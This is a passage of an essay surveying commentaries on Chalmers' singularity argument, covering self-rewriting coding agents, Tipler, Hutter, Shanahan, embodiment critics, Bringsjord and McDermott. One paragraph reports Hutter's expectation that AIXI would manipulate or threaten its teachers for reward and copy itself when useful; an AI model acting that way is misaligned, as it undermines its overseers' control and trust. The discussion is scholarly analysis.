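Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment again with the original agent making all the changes, so the agents could improve while the agent modifying them stayed the same. Progress started well and then quickly tapered off. This is some evidence, on a very small scale, for Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, because agents that were better at coding also seem to have been better at making coding agents.

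This is still a long way from an intelligence explosion. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, so the agents learned to use it better but couldn't make it more intelligent. They also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent only matched the best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, while the leading commercial systems scored higher. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a higher coding score means more skill at self-modification, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure that skill separately.

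Other systems inspired by the Gödel machine work somewhat differently. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Gödel Agent, which came slightly before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

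Chalmers was right to be cautious about the Gödel machine as Schmidhuber designed it. The systems now named after it depend on large language models, which did not exist in 2012, and they lack the original's distinctive guarantee. But Chalmers was asking about the next hundred years, and programs that measurably improve by rewriting themselves appeared within thirteen years. Schmidhuber was too confident about his design, but he was right that self-improving programs were no longer only a topic for philosophers.

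### Tipler's argument from physics

Chalmers' argument allows that a war or a ban might prevent superintelligence. In Tipler's *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), nothing can prevent it, because the known laws of physics require it. Chalmers' summary of the argument, with the physics filled in, goes roughly like this:

1. Quantum mechanics is unitary, which implies that information about the state of the universe never disappears.
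2. Black holes slowly evaporate, as Stephen Hawking showed. If one evaporated completely, the information about whatever had fallen into it would disappear, so none ever does.
3. In a universe that expanded for ever, every black hole would eventually evaporate completely. So the universe must stop expanding and collapse before that happens.
4. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy (roughly, disorder) can't decrease. But it would have to fall towards zero in the final collapse if there were event horizons, which are boundaries that no signal can cross back over. So there are no event horizons.
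5. A collapse without event horizons requires a universe that is finite in volume and an infinite series of "Kasner crushings", in which the universe collapses unevenly in different directions.
6. Only intelligent beings could bring these crushings about, and living things made of carbon would already have died in the extreme conditions. So artificial intelligence must exist to do it.

*The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography* (2001) already contains Tipler's argument from evaporating black holes to a universe with a finite future and no event horizons. He is optimistic about the singularity because he thinks life of any kind can survive only if it happens. He adds that an ethics built into science would stop the machines from destroying us.

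Chalmers, who is not a physicist, didn't try to assess Tipler's argument as a whole, but he expected most physicists to question its claims that evaporating black holes violate unitarity, that the universe must collapse, and that a universe which begins in a singularity or ends in a collapse must be finite in volume. He also made two objections that don't depend on physics. If carbon-based life can't survive the collapse, some natural form of life not based on carbon would serve as well as AI. And Tipler had given no reason why the crushings need more than human intelligence, so an AI at or below our level might be enough. The argument would then show only that physics requires some intelligence not based on carbon. Chalmers thinks this would still be a strong conclusion, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion.

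Another problem is that the argument gives no reason to expect superintelligence within centuries. A popular version, Edge's *Unpublicized Implications Of Hawking Black Hole Evaporation*, puts the lifetime of the black holes we observe at billions of trillions of years, so the universe could continue for a very long time before anyone had to steer its collapse. This version also requires dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, to turn off one day. Anyone who finds that hard to believe, or who finds it odd that physics should depend on what engineers do in the far future, can treat the conclusion as evidence that one of the earlier steps is wrong.

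### Hutter on whether anyone would notice

Marcus Hutter agreed with almost all of the target article, including its claim that the most likely defeater is that people won't want to go ahead, though he didn't think this very likely. But he felt that Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is, and that without a definition it is hard to know what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, perhaps beginning with uploaded people in something like the online world Second Life. He calls these programs insiders, and the biological humans who stay out of the simulation outsiders.

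In an inward explosion, insiders keep converting the same amount of matter into more efficient computers until they reach the physical limit. Outsiders could at first record what was happening and study it in slow motion, falling further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record anything except bulk properties such as heat. Hutter also argues from information theory that the insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an extremely advanced society might look like noise from the outside. Connecting human brains to the machines would help only for a while, because the biological part could not keep up.

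In an outward explosion, insiders convert more and more matter into computers that are no more efficient than before. Outsiders must then compete for matter with programs cleverer than they are. Hutter expects them to flee until the expanding computers, limited only by the speed of light, catch up with them.

Insiders might not notice much either. Hutter thinks an explosion is implausible if the simulation's computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. If the power grows and speeds up the whole simulated world evenly, its inhabitants feel no change. On Solomonoff's schedule, they would fit an endless future into four of our years, and if they could see out, they would see our world slowing to a halt. If the extra power instead goes into creating more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than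 an ant, but Hutter thinks it isn't obvious that this would continue without limit.

Greater speed doesn't always mean greater intelligence, but Hutter finds it hard to say exactly when it does. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings don't, it has more time to think between events and will probably make better decisions, until it runs out of useful information. If the surroundings speed up instead, the agent gets more information per decision but has less time to reason about it. If two programs always give the same answers but one is faster, it isn't clear that the faster one is more intelligent.

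Hutter's preferred definition makes the problem worse. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they scored it from zero to one, giving more weight to simpler environments. The top score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's mathematically defined agent that makes the best possible decisions given unlimited computing power. No real computer can run AIXI, but real machines can keep getting closer. On this measure intelligence has an upper limit, which at face value rules out an explosion.

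A change of scale can hide an upper limit on intelligence. Hutter's example is chess, where perfect play exists but is far beyond any computer. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score *I* rises steadily towards it. If we measure by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000, so the score goes to infinity while the play improves only slightly. Chalmers had noticed that rescaling can make a real explosion disappear, but in Hutter's example it creates the appearance of one. Hutter prefers the original scale for chess, but he allows that among machines close to AIXI a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive. He also can't rule out that humans are already close to the upper limit, although he doubts it.

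This makes Hutter an unusual wholehearted advocate. He predicts that a technological explosion deserving the name singularity may happen this century. He thinks a speed explosion is inevitable in his scenario, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson rated Hutter's article the best response apart from his own and remarked that Hutter wasn't sure anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster.

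Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice. Even an inward explosion would probably affect the world outside, and an outward one might involve a brief period of contact, or else "sudden death". He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process. Insiders would probably find some processes that had not accelerated and could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms would also change how they thought, and they could notice this even during a speed explosion.

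This last point is the better answer to Hutter, because the insiders would learn from unaccelerated clocks only that they were faster. Chalmers accepts that the line between speed and intelligence is blurred. He thinks a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. He suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, which we can do reasonably well, and then deciding which to call intelligence. That seems enough for his argument, which requires each generation to be more capable than the last. This could be true even if nobody were able to observe it.

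### Life in Hutter's simulated society

Hutter's predictions about this society are bleaker than his tone suggests. Computing power will always be scarce because the inhabitants will use up whatever there is. Those who want more of it will tend to get more and spread, so before long most inhabitants will compete for resources and be hostile except where peace benefits them more. He compares this with our world, where economic competition has largely replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He expects the competition to favour intelligence and push the society towards a population of near-AIXIs. It might not, because bacteria survive and replicate very successfully without intelligence, as he notes. He also allows for quite different outcomes, such as a world government that limits individual freedom or a world with a single inhabitant.

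AIXI has the advantage that researchers can study its behaviour mathematically. Hutter thinks it would probably listen to its teachers, and would also manipulate or threaten them if that brought it more reward. It would probably copy itself if copies served its goals. Whether it would kill itself would depend on whether its teachers had raised it to expect heaven or hell.

Hutter expects other changes long before any singularity. Copying a simulated person would cost almost nothing, so he thinks there would be many more kinds of people and much less concern for each of them. Someone with yesterday's backup might take up hobbies that could kill them. Governments would stop paying Hutter's salary once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free. He suggests that it may become ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or kill AIs at will if they are abundant or have backups.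 Hutter may well be right that people will care less about lives that are cheap to produce, but it doesn't follow that treating AIs this way would be acceptable, because a copy might suffer as much as the original. Chalmers calls Hutter's discussion of these social consequences "well-taken" but doesn't go into it.

### Different kinds of superior mind

Burton Voorhees, a mathematician, considered how superintelligent systems might differ from us in sensory as well as cognitive intelligence. Awret describes Voorhees's subject as the consequences of exponential advances in artificial senses. This bears on Hutter's worry that, if humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, machines with enormous computing power but human-like limits on input and output might not be incomprehensibly more intelligent than us. Machines with much better senses would not have those limits. But by Hutter's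 reasoning, better senses alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent with limited computing power can use only so much information. Chalmers mentions Voorhees in a single sentence and raises no objection.

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, requires AI+ to differ in kind from human-level AI. Just making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous wouldn't be enough. To find something that would qualify, he looks for a limit built into human thinking, and he thinks he finds one in philosophy.

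Shanahan starts from the ability to distinguish how things seem from how they are, which human infants and many animals lack. A *pre-reflective* mind has this ability, so it can form hypotheses, test them and know that it might be wrong. Most people are like this most of the time. A *reflective* mind goes on to wonder whether it is wrong about everything, as Descartes did. The only certainty left is its own thinking, so it comes to see itself as a self cut off from the world and can't explain how the two fit together. Shanahan thinks this causes the mind–body problem, and that we can't solve it because we are convinced there must be a fact of the matter about what consciousness is.

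A *post-reflective* mind has been through all this and no longer asks the question. Shanahan's model is the later Wittgenstein, who wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either". Shanahan reads such remarks as attempts to make the reader give up the question by showing that both answers are unacceptable. He finds the same strategy in Buddhism. In one discourse the Buddha refuses to answer ten metaphysical questions, and in a Zen exercise a man hanging from a branch by his teeth must answer a fundamental question, although he will fall if he opens his mouth. A post-reflective person would behave normally in everyday life but would not worry, for example, about whether he would survive uploading, because he would no longer think of himself as a bounded self.

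Shanahan doubts that many humans have reached this condition, because we evolved to protect ourselves, but AI might find it easier. He borrows from the philosopher John Campbell the idea of creatures that often split and merge, passing on their memories each time, and adds stable periods long enough for a train of thought. Such creatures could do science and wonder whether they were being deceived. But they would have little use for a lasting self, so where Descartes concluded "I think", they would conclude only that there is thought. Software minds could live like this, because digital memories are easy to copy and combine.

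Shanahan goes further and argues that this is the only path a superior mind could take. Sophisticated thinking, he suggests, requires many parallel processes working as a unified whole. A unified whole can suffer, and if it can reflect, it will want to be free of suffering and therefore to become post-reflective. A post-reflective mind would have no egocentric motives, so there is no reason to expect it to want to improve itself or create successors. The explosion could then stop at AI+, and satori, the Zen term for awakening, would be a motivational defeater. Shanahan doesn't predict this outcome. He notes that the change isn't tied to any level of intelligence, so superintelligence might arrive first.

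Chalmers was struck that Shanahan's superintelligent beings hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself favours. He joked that, by the same reasoning, AI++ systems "will certainly be dualists!" He thinks they are more likely to have philosophical insights we haven't anticipated, and that these may be our best hope of progress on the problem of consciousness.

The joke is a little unfair, because Shanahan does give a reason why beings without our evolutionary history might think differently. His reason concerns the self more than consciousness, though. Creatures that say "there is thought" instead of "I think" may not worry about personal survival, but they can still ask why physical processes come with any experience.

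The suggestion that satori might stop the explosion also depends on Shanahan's definition of AI+. He accepts that there could be any number of powerful and destructive AIs that never become post-reflective. He wouldn't count them as AI+, but some could qualify under Chalmers' definition, and they wouldn't have that reason to stop building successors.

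## The objection that intelligence needs a body, a brain or a culture

Francis Heylighen, Susan Greenfield and Chris Nunn doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen the way Chalmers described in the target article, because they thought his account of intelligence left out something essential. Chalmers groups them by what they worried an AI would lack: a body for Heylighen, understanding for Greenfield and a culture for Nunn.

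Their worries are strongest in combination. Human intelligence evolved in animals that had to find food and avoid being eaten, and each new person acquires it over some twenty years of handling objects and dealing with other people. A program sealed inside a computer has only the information its makers gave it, and running it a million times faster only lets it go over that information faster. If intelligence is limited more by contact with the world than by thinking speed, a chain of machines designing better machines would soon run out of new things to learn.

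### Heylighen's brain in a vat

Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The title of his commentary, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds false experiences to a brain in a tank. Heylighen argues that Chalmers' AI would be in the same position as that brain, and that intelligence could not arise under those conditions.

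He relies on a view of the mind as embodied, embedded and extended. Intelligence is *embodied* if it depends on having a body that senses and acts. For example, a fielder can catch a ball without calculating its path, by running so that the ball keeps rising steadily in his view. Intelligence is *embedded* if it depends on the surroundings, as when a cook lays out the ingredients in order instead of remembering the recipe. It is *extended* if things outside the head do part of the thinking, an idea that Chalmers himself developed with the philosopher Andy Clark.

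Heylighen emphasises a large and continuous flow of information in both directions. Someone walking through a wood sees, hears and feels a great deal at every moment, and each step changes what they sense next, so they notice a wrong guess about the ground at once. A simulated wood contains only what its programmers put in. Chalmers had suggested building the first AI systems in virtual worlds for safety. According to Awret, Heylighen thought this would greatly limit the systems' abilities, partly because nobody could simulate senses that evolution had refined for hundreds of millions of years.

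How much this objection matters depends on the task. Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing only against themselves, because the rules fully define those games, but nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or politics.

Awret reads Heylighen as rejecting both main premises of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that we will be able to emulate it. Heylighen's objection seems to count only against the second. A thermostat is useless without a room to heat, but it is still a machine. If the brain depends on its surroundings in the same way, we may have to supply surroundings as well as emulate the brain.

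Heylighen also thought that an AI without values would improve more and more slowly. In Chalmers's account, a lack of values acts like a shortage of some resource, so intelligence approaches a limit instead of exploding. For example, if the first generation gains ten points of intelligence and every later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty points. Values could plausibly matter here because a designer needs some standard for what counts as a better design, and a machine without values would have to get that standard from somebody else.

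Chalmers called this point intriguing but replied that Heylighen's only reason for it was that values require a rich environment, so an AI in a rich environment would not have the problem. This reply seems too quick, because a camera and a robot arm would give a machine more information without making it care about any of it. Animals care about food and danger because those that didn't left fewer descendants. AI developers could imitate that process or program the goals directly, but either would take more work.

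A standard can also become too easy to rank the best candidates. If two of the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues evolved had solved every test problem, their scores would have been equal, and somebody would have had to write harder problems to find out which was better.

Heylighen doesn't deny that superhuman intelligence is possible, although Chalmers counts him among the outright sceptics. Heylighen expects it to emerge from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain. A network far more capable than any person might even qualify as AI++ under Chalmers' definitions. Chalmers counts a mind with nonbiological parts as artificial, and in his reply he speaks of intelligent "systems" instead of "machines", to allow for an explosion in enhanced humans. Chalmers and Heylighen disagree about whether superhuman intelligence could arise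 inside a sealed machine, and therefore how fast it could arise, because a network that relies on people can't run much faster than they do.

### Greenfield on understanding and living neurons

In *The Singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers*, Greenfield (2012) offers "reality checks" from neuroscience against arguments she calls elegant and challenging. According to Awret, she holds that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". She also objects to a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. She accepts the idea as logical and plausible but thinks it is meaningless and unhelpful in reality.

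Greenfield's reason is that neurons adapt to new situations, which neuroscientists call plasticity. The connections between neurons strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with use, and each neuron's behaviour depends on its chemical surroundings. So an artificial part that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron does today would soon respond wrongly, because the real neuron would have changed. The copy would have to change in the same way, and Greenfield notes that this would require reproducing all the chemical and biochemical machinery that makes the change possible.

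Chalmers agrees that a simulation would need all the relevant machinery, but he considers this a difference in degree, not in kind. If a computer can simulate how a neuron responds to signals, it can also simulate how the response changes. He concedes that this may not be realistic soon, but he expects simulations of single neurons, including how they connect and adapt, to be very good by 2100.

This is a good answer on behalf of brain emulation, where the whole brain is inside the computer and simulated chemicals only have to affect simulated cells. It is less convincing for gradual replacement, where the artificial part sits among living neurons. That part has to release and absorb real chemicals and form new connections with cells that are themselves changing, all in a very small space. Greenfield's objection therefore bears more on gradual uploading, one of the ways Chalmers hopes people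 could join a world of superintelligent machines, than on whether there will be such machines. Even for gradual uploading, the objection is that it would be difficult, not that it would be impossible.

Greenfield's claim that the brain is non-computational could be more damaging, but it is ambiguous. If it means only that the brain's activity isn't itself a computation, the same is true of the weather, which computers can simulate. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but a simulated brain could send its output to a real arm or loudspeaker, and Chalmers judges intelligence entirely by output. To block his argument, Greenfield would have to claim that no computer could even approximate what the brain does. Even then, Chalmers' reply to Penrose would apply, because engineers could build machines that use the same non-computational processes.

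On understanding, Chalmers replies that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing, and that it still works if "intelligence" is replaced with "understanding" throughout. Emulation and evolution would still give us reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, better methods would lead to machines that understood more, and those machines would be better at making machines with even greater understanding.

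Substituting understanding for behaviour weakens Chalmers's argument more than he admits. In the target article, an emulation counts as intelligent because it behaves like a person. If intelligence means understanding, and understanding needs consciousness, as Greenfield thinks, then an emulation is intelligent only if it is conscious. Chalmers thinks it probably would be, but Searle and Block disagree, and his definition was supposed to avoid that dispute. The argument from evolution, on which he relies less, is less affected because it doesn't depend on emulation. He could also keep his behavioural definition and accept Greenfield's use of the word "understanding", since his conclusion doesn't require machines to understand in her sense.

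### Nunn and information that depends on context

In his commentary "More Splodge than Singularity?", the psychiatrist Nunn argues, according to Awret's summary, that it is hard to improve our definition of intelligence because information is intrinsically contextual. Chalmers takes the missing factor to be culture.

Engineers usually measure information by how much a message reduces uncertainty, regardless of what the message means. A shout of "fire" may sound the same in a theatre and on a rifle range, but it tells people to do different things. They understand which is meant because they have learned from other people what theatres and rifle ranges are for. If information always depends on context like this, intelligence can't be just a quantity of information processed. Someone who is brilliant at understanding one society may be hopeless in another. The claim that one mind is a hundred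 times as intelligent as another might then have no clear meaning outside a particular setting.

Chalmers' best reply to this is the version of his argument that uses specific abilities such as programming, since we can compare two programmers without a universal scale of intelligence. Nunn could answer that programming depends on context too, because a good program is one that does what somebody wants. But we can still compare programmers as long as the context stays roughly the same from one generation of machines to the next. If machines came to write programs only for each other, people might no longer be able to tell what counts as an improvement.

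### Building in a body and a culture

Chalmers replies that AI developers can provide both embodiment and culture. They could put an AI in a robot body, surrounded by other intelligent systems. Or they could extend brain emulation, on which one of his arguments relies, to include the brain's physical and cultural environment. He admits that this would require more resources. In answering Plotnitsky, he allows another century for embodiment and interaction with the environment, but concedes that his estimates are not science.

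This answers the claim that AI is impossible. Heylighen's and Nunn's arguments, as Chalmers and Awret report them, don't show that only living bodies can do what bodies do for intelligence. A critic could reply that a living body is more than a set of sensors, because a living thing has to keep itself alive and a robot doesn't. The critic would then need to explain which abilities depend on that, and why a robot that had to look after itself couldn't have them.

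The answer is weaker at defending the claim that the explosion would be fast. Even if a machine thinks a thousand times faster, objects take just as long to fall and crops just as long to grow. Suppose that each generation must spend a fixed time learning from the real world, while thinking time follows Solomonoff's schedule and adds only about four years in total. The table shows how long the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would then take.

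| Time each generation spends learning from the world | Time for all 49 generations |
|---|---|
| One month | 8 years |
| One year | 53 years |
| Five years | 249 years |
| Twenty years, like a human childhood | 984 years |

Chalmers expected the move from AI+ to AI++ to take decades. That would leave time for each generation of AI to spend about a year in contact with the world, but not as long as a human childhood. An explosion lasting days would leave almost no time for such contact.

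Unlike children, robots could copy what one of them had learned to all the others and to the next generation. A thousand robots could also run a thousand experiments at once, and cleverer machines would probably need fewer experiments, so an estimate of twenty years per generation seems far too pessimistic. But extra robots don't shorten an experiment that has to run for ten years, such as a test for a drug's delayed side effects.

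A simulated environment avoids the waiting because it can speed up along with the mind inside it. It can also supply a culture, though perhaps only with far more computing power, because a simulated society needs simulated people and each may require as much computation as the original emulation. But the inhabitants of such a world can learn from it only what follows from what its builders put into it. That would be enough for mathematics, and perhaps for chemistry if the builders had the physics right and enormous computing power. To find out whether the simulation was accurate, however, the machines would have to check it against the real world, at the real world's pace.

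The "build it in" reply therefore preserves the claim that Chalmers actually made, which allows decades for each step, but accepting it means conceding that outside events would partly set the pace. That concession matters more for the speed explosion, which depends on design cycles shrinking towards zero.

### Language models that never had a body

Since 2012, AI companies have carried out something like a test of the objection. They train large language models mostly on text. Many of these models now also learn from images, but they have nothing like the constant exchange with the world that Heylighen thought necessary. They already do many intellectual tasks at least as well as an average person, as Chalmers said in his 2026 interview. So the embodied view is wrong if it means that a system without a body would be poor at such tasks.

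The lack of a body does seem to affect language models. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 words on scales such as how emotional a word is, how strongly it involves smell, or how much it involves moving the hands. The models' ratings were most like people's on scales that had little to do with the body, less so on the senses, and least so on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's ratings on the visual scales.

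This supports Heylighen only modestly. A model that underrates how much the word "rose" involves smell may still reason well about roses. And if images narrowed the gap for vision, touch and movement data might narrow the remaining gaps, as Chalmers' reply suggests.

The success of language models also gives some support to Nunn. Their training text records what billions of people with bodies did, saw and argued about, so the models have a culture even though they have no childhood. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues argue in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that people should stop thinking of these models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, a language model is closer to a part of Heylighen's Global Brain than to Chalmers'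 AI.

Even if the models' abilities come from culture, the comparison with print doesn't follow. People get most of their knowledge from others too, and we still consider them intelligent. Culture was also much easier to build in than Chalmers' reply suggested, because developers could use what people had already written instead of a simulated society or a robot. This doesn't settle whether a system that learned from our culture can go far beyond it without gathering new information.

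An AI in a sealed machine can probably keep improving at tasks where a computer can check the answers, as self-rewriting coding agents do. Mathematics is similar, because software can verify many proofs. The natural sciences may be different, because often only experiments can settle a question, which fits Hassabis' expectation that they would be harder for AI. In Chalmers' terms, this would be a correlation obstacle, because programming ability might grow explosively inside the machine while the ability to do biology improved only as fast as experiments allowed.

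## The objection that machines cannot pass certain limits

Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Igor Aleksander each argued that the chain of ever better machines would run into a limit. Giving a machine a robot body or a library of human writing would not answer their objections. Bringsjord based this limit on the theory of computation, McDermott on the way that improvements add up, and Aleksander on how well a designer must understand itself.

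### Bringsjord's two classes of machine

Bringsjord is a philosopher and logician who runs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle" he sorts machines by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. His class M2 contains Turing machines, which Alan Turing devised in 1936. These are idealised computers that follow a fixed list of rules for reading and writing symbols one at a time. They are slow, but they can eventually compute anything an ordinary computer can, so a laptop and a data centre both belong in M2.

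There are well-defined problems that no machine in M2 can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program, H, always decided this correctly. We could then write a program, D, that runs H on D itself, then stops if H predicts that D will run for ever and runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

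A super-Turing machine, in Bringsjord's class M3, is a hypothetical machine that can compute what Turing machines can't. For example, a machine that took half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and so on, would finish infinitely many steps in one second. It could run any program and determine whether it ever stopped.

In his reply, Chalmers answers two arguments that Bringsjord bases on this distinction. The main one needs an assumption about AI++, which appears here as the third premise:

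1. The AI that people build is in M2.
2. A machine in M2 can never create a machine in M3.
3. AI++ would have to be in M3.
4. So the chain can never get from ordinary AI to AI++, and one of Chalmers' premises is false.

According to the other argument, humans are in M3 but have only M2 resources for creating AI, so AI will stay in M2 and never reach the human level. This would make the equivalence premise false, whereas the main argument allows human-level AI but stops the chain later.

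### Chalmers' four replies

Chalmers first rejects the assumption that AI++ would have to be in M3. If people are in M2, then so are mice and apes, and there is an enormous range of intelligence between a mouse and Einstein. Chalmers notes that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is close to the top of M2. This seems decisive against Bringsjord's main argument, because computational class ignores speed and whether a program is good or useless, and so leaves out most of what we mean by intelligence.

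Hutter's definition supports Bringsjord a little, because no Turing machine can compute exactly what AIXI, the agent with the top score, would do. On that definition, perfect intelligence is beyond M2. But AI++ only has to be far more intelligent than us, and machines in M2 can keep getting closer to AIXI. *A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) also ranks minds by computational power, in an infinite hierarchy that includes systems above the human level. Wiedermann therefore also has to explain why a cleverer mind should have to compute things that a less clever one can't compute at all.

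Chalmers next replies to the claim that M2 can't create M3. The theory of computation rules this out only for a machine limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI that can observe and manipulate them could use ordinary instructions to have a super-Turing machine built. Similarly, a program can't calculate truly random numbers, but it can order a device that counts radioactive decays.

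Solomonoff's speed explosion would be another example. If design cycles kept halving forever, the computers would complete infinitely many steps within four years, which would put them in M3. Presumably physics rules this out, rather than a theorem about what machines can create.

The remaining replies concern the claim that humans are in M3. Chalmers says that Bringsjord gives no argument for it in his commentary, though elsewhere he has appealed, as Lucas did, to Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is some true statement it cannot prove. The argument is that we can see this statement is true, so we must be more than any such system. The usual answer is that we can see this only if we know the system is consistent. If our own reasoning followed some enormously complicated system, we might have no way of knowing whether it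 was consistent.

If people had the powers of M3, as Bringsjord claims, those powers ought to show up somewhere. A program could test every even number above 2 in turn and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. A machine that could solve the halting problem could determine whether this program stops. When Bringsjord wrote, mathematicians had been trying to answer that question for 270 years. Their failure to answer it doesn't prove that people are in M2, because there could be weaker forms of super-Turing ability, but it suggests that the burden of proof is on Bringsjord. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), the "yes" half of a proposed debate book in which Bringsjord would argue "no", treats computability as a mathematical notion, so proving that some part of thinking is uncomputable would take a mathematical argument.

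Finally, Chalmers replies, much as he had to Penrose, that even if humans are in M3, engineers could build a machine that uses whatever natural process puts us there. This wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a nonphysical mind puts us in M3, but that person is rejecting the premise that the brain is a machine, and the distinction between M2 and M3 adds nothing to that objection.

Bringsjord could fall back on the weaker claim that the equivalence premise isn't certain, because it is logically possible that people are in M3 and that we can only build machines in M2. Chalmers could agree. He offered the premise as plausible, and a possibility that nobody has reason to believe in hardly makes it less plausible.

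### McDermott's shrinking improvements

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, granted that AI+ is possible but doubted that AI++ is. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, reported that the journal printed a faulty draft because of a miscommunication with the editors. The corrected version that McDermott put on his Yale web page is the one to read.

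His first objection, which Chalmers quotes, is that Chalmers' induction is unsound because the improvements could get smaller:

1. Every machine in the chain might design a better one, with each improvement exponentially smaller than the last.
2. The total of such a series of improvements approaches a limit.
3. So the chain could go on for ever without reaching AI++.

The word "exponentially" matters here because improvements that keep shrinking can still add up without limit. The table shows the total gain in intelligence for three patterns, where δ is the size of the first improvement.

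| Pattern of improvement | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gain is δ | 10δ | 50δ | 1,000δ | none |
| The *n*th gain is δ/*n* | 2.9δ | 4.5δ | 7.5δ | none |
| Each gain is 10% smaller than the last | 6.5δ | 9.9δ | just under 10δ | 10δ |

If the gains are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on, their total has no limit, but it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10δ, so a chain like that wouldn't lead to AI++ "soon after" AI+. But a limit doesn't prevent AI++ if it is high enough. If AI++ were 8δ above the starting point, the series whose gains shrink by 10% each generation would get there in 16 generations and then level off. So the question is how far improvements get, and how quickly, before they become negligible.

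Chalmers replies that McDermott has overlooked the definition under which every step of the induction is a gain of at least δ. A series of ever smaller gains therefore doesn't fit the premises, and the argument is valid.

That meets the formal point, but a definition can't make improvements continue. If I define a stage of a climb as a hundred metres of height, it follows that enough stages would take me above any mountain, but not that there is a next stage. Similarly, if improvements shrink below δ after AI₅, there is no AI₆ by that definition. The argument then fails because its premise that each AIₙ will be followed by an AIₙ₊₁ is false.

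Chalmers accepts that one can question this premise, which he derives from the proportionality thesis, but says McDermott's formal point gives no reason to. Chalmers is right, since McDermott showed only that improvements could shrink and would need evidence that they will. But Chalmers also needs evidence that they won't, and he admits that he has no knockdown argument. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, although McDermott's shrinking series is a way of denying it.

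Thorstad later pressed the same point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support and that Chalmers' defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* turns the objection into a question about measurable returns to software research.

### Whether any method extends without limit

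McDermott also objected that Chalmers relies on extendible methods, and that no method is extendible without limit. This is plausible as a general principle. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* supports the opposite intuition with the observation that all known software seems improvable, but some software is nearly as good as it can be. A program that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs can't guarantee to finish in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, invented in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million, so no such program can improve on that guarantee by more than 3%.

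Chalmers answers that he needs extendible methods only for the short step from AI to AI+. He expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing better methods, so the later steps don't depend on any one of them. Ordinary extension, which he calls hill-climbing, improves a design by small changes and gets stuck when every small change makes it worse. He contrasts this with "hill-leaping", in which the designer understands the problem well enough to jump to a quite different design with more room for improvement.

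The history of aircraft fits both men's views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits and then replaced it, as Chalmers would expect. But the last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that speed record still stands. The post attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater rather than a limit on what engineers can do.

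Chalmers has a fallback in case we are already close to the best algorithms. McDermott allows that AI+ is possible, so there could be hundreds of AI+ systems running very fast. Together they might match his example of a Manhattan Project completed in one second, which he considers quite close to a singularity. But they would have to think about 160 million times as fast as people, which is more than 27 doublings in speed. Much of the Manhattan Project's five years went into building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking would have shortened much less, so the fallback works better for mathematics than for projects that need physical production.

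### P and NP

McDermott (2012) also tried to prove that extendible methods, in Chalmers' sense, don't exist unless P = NP, and stated the theorem informally.

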